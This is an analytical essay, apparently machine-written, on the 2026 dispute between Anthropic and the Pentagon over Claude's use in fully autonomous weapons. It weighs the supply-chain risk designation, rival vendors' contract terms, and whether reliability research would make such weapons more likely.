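Anthropic feared that Claude would attack something it should not, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to do something it should. If engineers train a model to refuse certain orders, Anthropic may consider this safety work and the Pentagon may consider it a defect. Such training makes military use less likely, whereas the usual worry is that safety research makes it more likely. The appeals ruling gives companies that want defence contracts a reason to do less of this training and to put more effort into accuracy and obedience.

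How strongly the designation discourages other vendors from refusing a military use depends on what Anthropic was punished for. The appeals court's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to the company's refusal, while Lin traced it to the company's public criticism. If Lin is right, a vendor might avoid punishment by refusing quietly, but if the appeals court is right, even a quiet refusal puts its military business at risk.

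### Whether unreliability kept the weapon out of use

Unreliability may not have been the only obstacle to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If Claude had become extremely reliable on 26 February, Anthropic would have lost its main objection and might have signed the contract. But no autonomous weapon built around Claude is known to have been held up by the lack of a contract. Somebody would still have had to design one, test it and take it through the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

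If Claude had stayed the same and Anthropic had signed anyway, the contract would no longer have been an obstacle. But the weapon would still have needed a design and a review, and the reviewers might have rejected it as unreliable. Removing either the contractual obstacle or the reliability problem would probably not have put a weapon into use that year. Brimstone was different because the missile and the aircraft already existed and the war was already under way.

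The immediate obstacle to a contract was therefore the vendor's refusal, and unreliability mattered because it was the vendor's reason for refusing. We cannot tell whether American officers would have distrusted Claude in this role, because the dispute ended before anyone had to ask them.

The refusal also did not affect the most common military use of Claude. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran campaign even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A system that suggests targets for people to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, so the disputed limit did not cover it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. This permitted use is therefore the first place to look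 for an effect on the total number of attacks, because more reliable target suggestions could have increased the number of targets without any change to the contract.

### Other vendors and their terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon went from one approved vendor of frontier models for classified work to eight. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of 11 September, the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities," according to Freedom Bunker.

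The January AI strategy required every AI contract to include a clause permitting any lawful use, so the new vendors presumably accepted one, though they may have negotiated additions. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his description is poor evidence of what the layer could do.

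A promise to use a model only lawfully does not keep it out of autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons if they pass review. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive or waive the review. Anthropic's terms would have required the company's agreement, as well as the reviewers' approval, before a weapon could use Claude. A clause that allows all lawful uses, with no other restrictions, removes the need for Anthropic's agreement.

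Suppose the maker and the reviewers would each wrongly approve one unready weapon in five. If they judged independently, both would approve an unready weapon 4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the reviewers alone. In practice the reviewers would rely partly on the maker's data, so a second check would prevent fewer mistakes than this.

The number of vendors matters because a buyer needs only one that is willing. If each of eight vendors had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, all eight would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. In practice, their decisions are not independent. They have all seen what happened to Anthropic, which makes refusal less likely. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and staff who feel strongly enough can make it harder for their own company to agree.

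A refusal can make the eventual weapon worse. Suppose a weapon would make 400 wrongful attacks in a war if it used Claude and 600 if it used a willing rival's model. If Anthropic agrees, the Pentagon uses Claude. If Anthropic refuses, either nobody builds the weapon or the Pentagon builds it with the rival's model. The refusal lowers the expected number of wrongful attacks only if it has more than a one in three chance of stopping the weapon. A chance that high might have been likely with one vendor, but it is much harder to believe with eight.

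The case supports the reply that a supplier's caution will not stop a determined government, but it does so better for language models in general than for weapons. Replacing a model that summarises intelligence reports is easier than finding a company willing to let its model choose whom to kill, and the switch to new vendors does not show that any of them has agreed to that in practice.

### What the offered research would have changed

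Amodei did not describe the research he had offered, but the court record suggests why Anthropic would want the Pentagon's help with it. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or monitor its models on classified networks, so it learns about failures there only if the Pentagon reports them. With the Pentagon's help, its engineers could have tested Claude on realistic orders, false reports and jammed communications, and studied its failures.

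If the work to make Claude more reliable had succeeded, it would have removed Anthropic's main objection and produced the sort of evidence that the Pentagon's reviewers ask for. Critics who worry about safety research normally have to infer that an improvement would make a weapon more acceptable. In this case, the manufacturer said publicly that it was withholding its product because of unreliability, and offered to help fix the problem.

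If the work had failed, officials as well as the company might have decided to hold back. It would have been particularly useful for both sides to agree in advance on how many trials without a wrongful attack were enough, because they could then have argued about results instead of about who was in charge.

The Pentagon's response supports the reply. It did not accept the offer, and demanded unrestricted access to the model as it was. A buyer held back by unreliability would normally welcome help with it. But the Pentagon may have had other reasons, such as its own research programmes or a reluctance to depend further on a supplier it was arguing with. It also says it wants reliable AI, and the June memorandum made that a priority.

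The likely effect of reliability research changed during the year. In February, Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified work, so solving its reliability problem might have led to a weapon that Anthropic would otherwise have blocked. By the autumn the Pentagon had other models, and Anthropic's refusal blocked much less. The research would then mainly have reduced errors in weapons the Pentagon could pursue without Claude, provided that it worked on the other models too. A published test of whether a model obeys the limits of its orders would help with all eight vendors' models, unlike a fix for a quirk in Claude.

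### Whether the judgment still stood late in 2026

Anthropic was still defending the limit in October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, its rehearing petition said that it had agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. This suggests that the company had not changed its mind, although it could hardly have abandoned the limit during a lawsuit about it. The petition does not show how reliable Claude had become since February. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic also forbade the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, but neither is among the two remaining limits in the court record.

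Amodei judged that the models of February 2026 were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and companies have replaced their models quickly since then. His reason for refusing would no longer apply if Anthropic decided that a later Claude was reliable enough. If the company then let the Pentagon put that model in an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon used the weapon for attacks it would not otherwise have made, this would be a documented case of reliability research leading to more autonomous attacks. As of December 2026, none of this is known to have happened.
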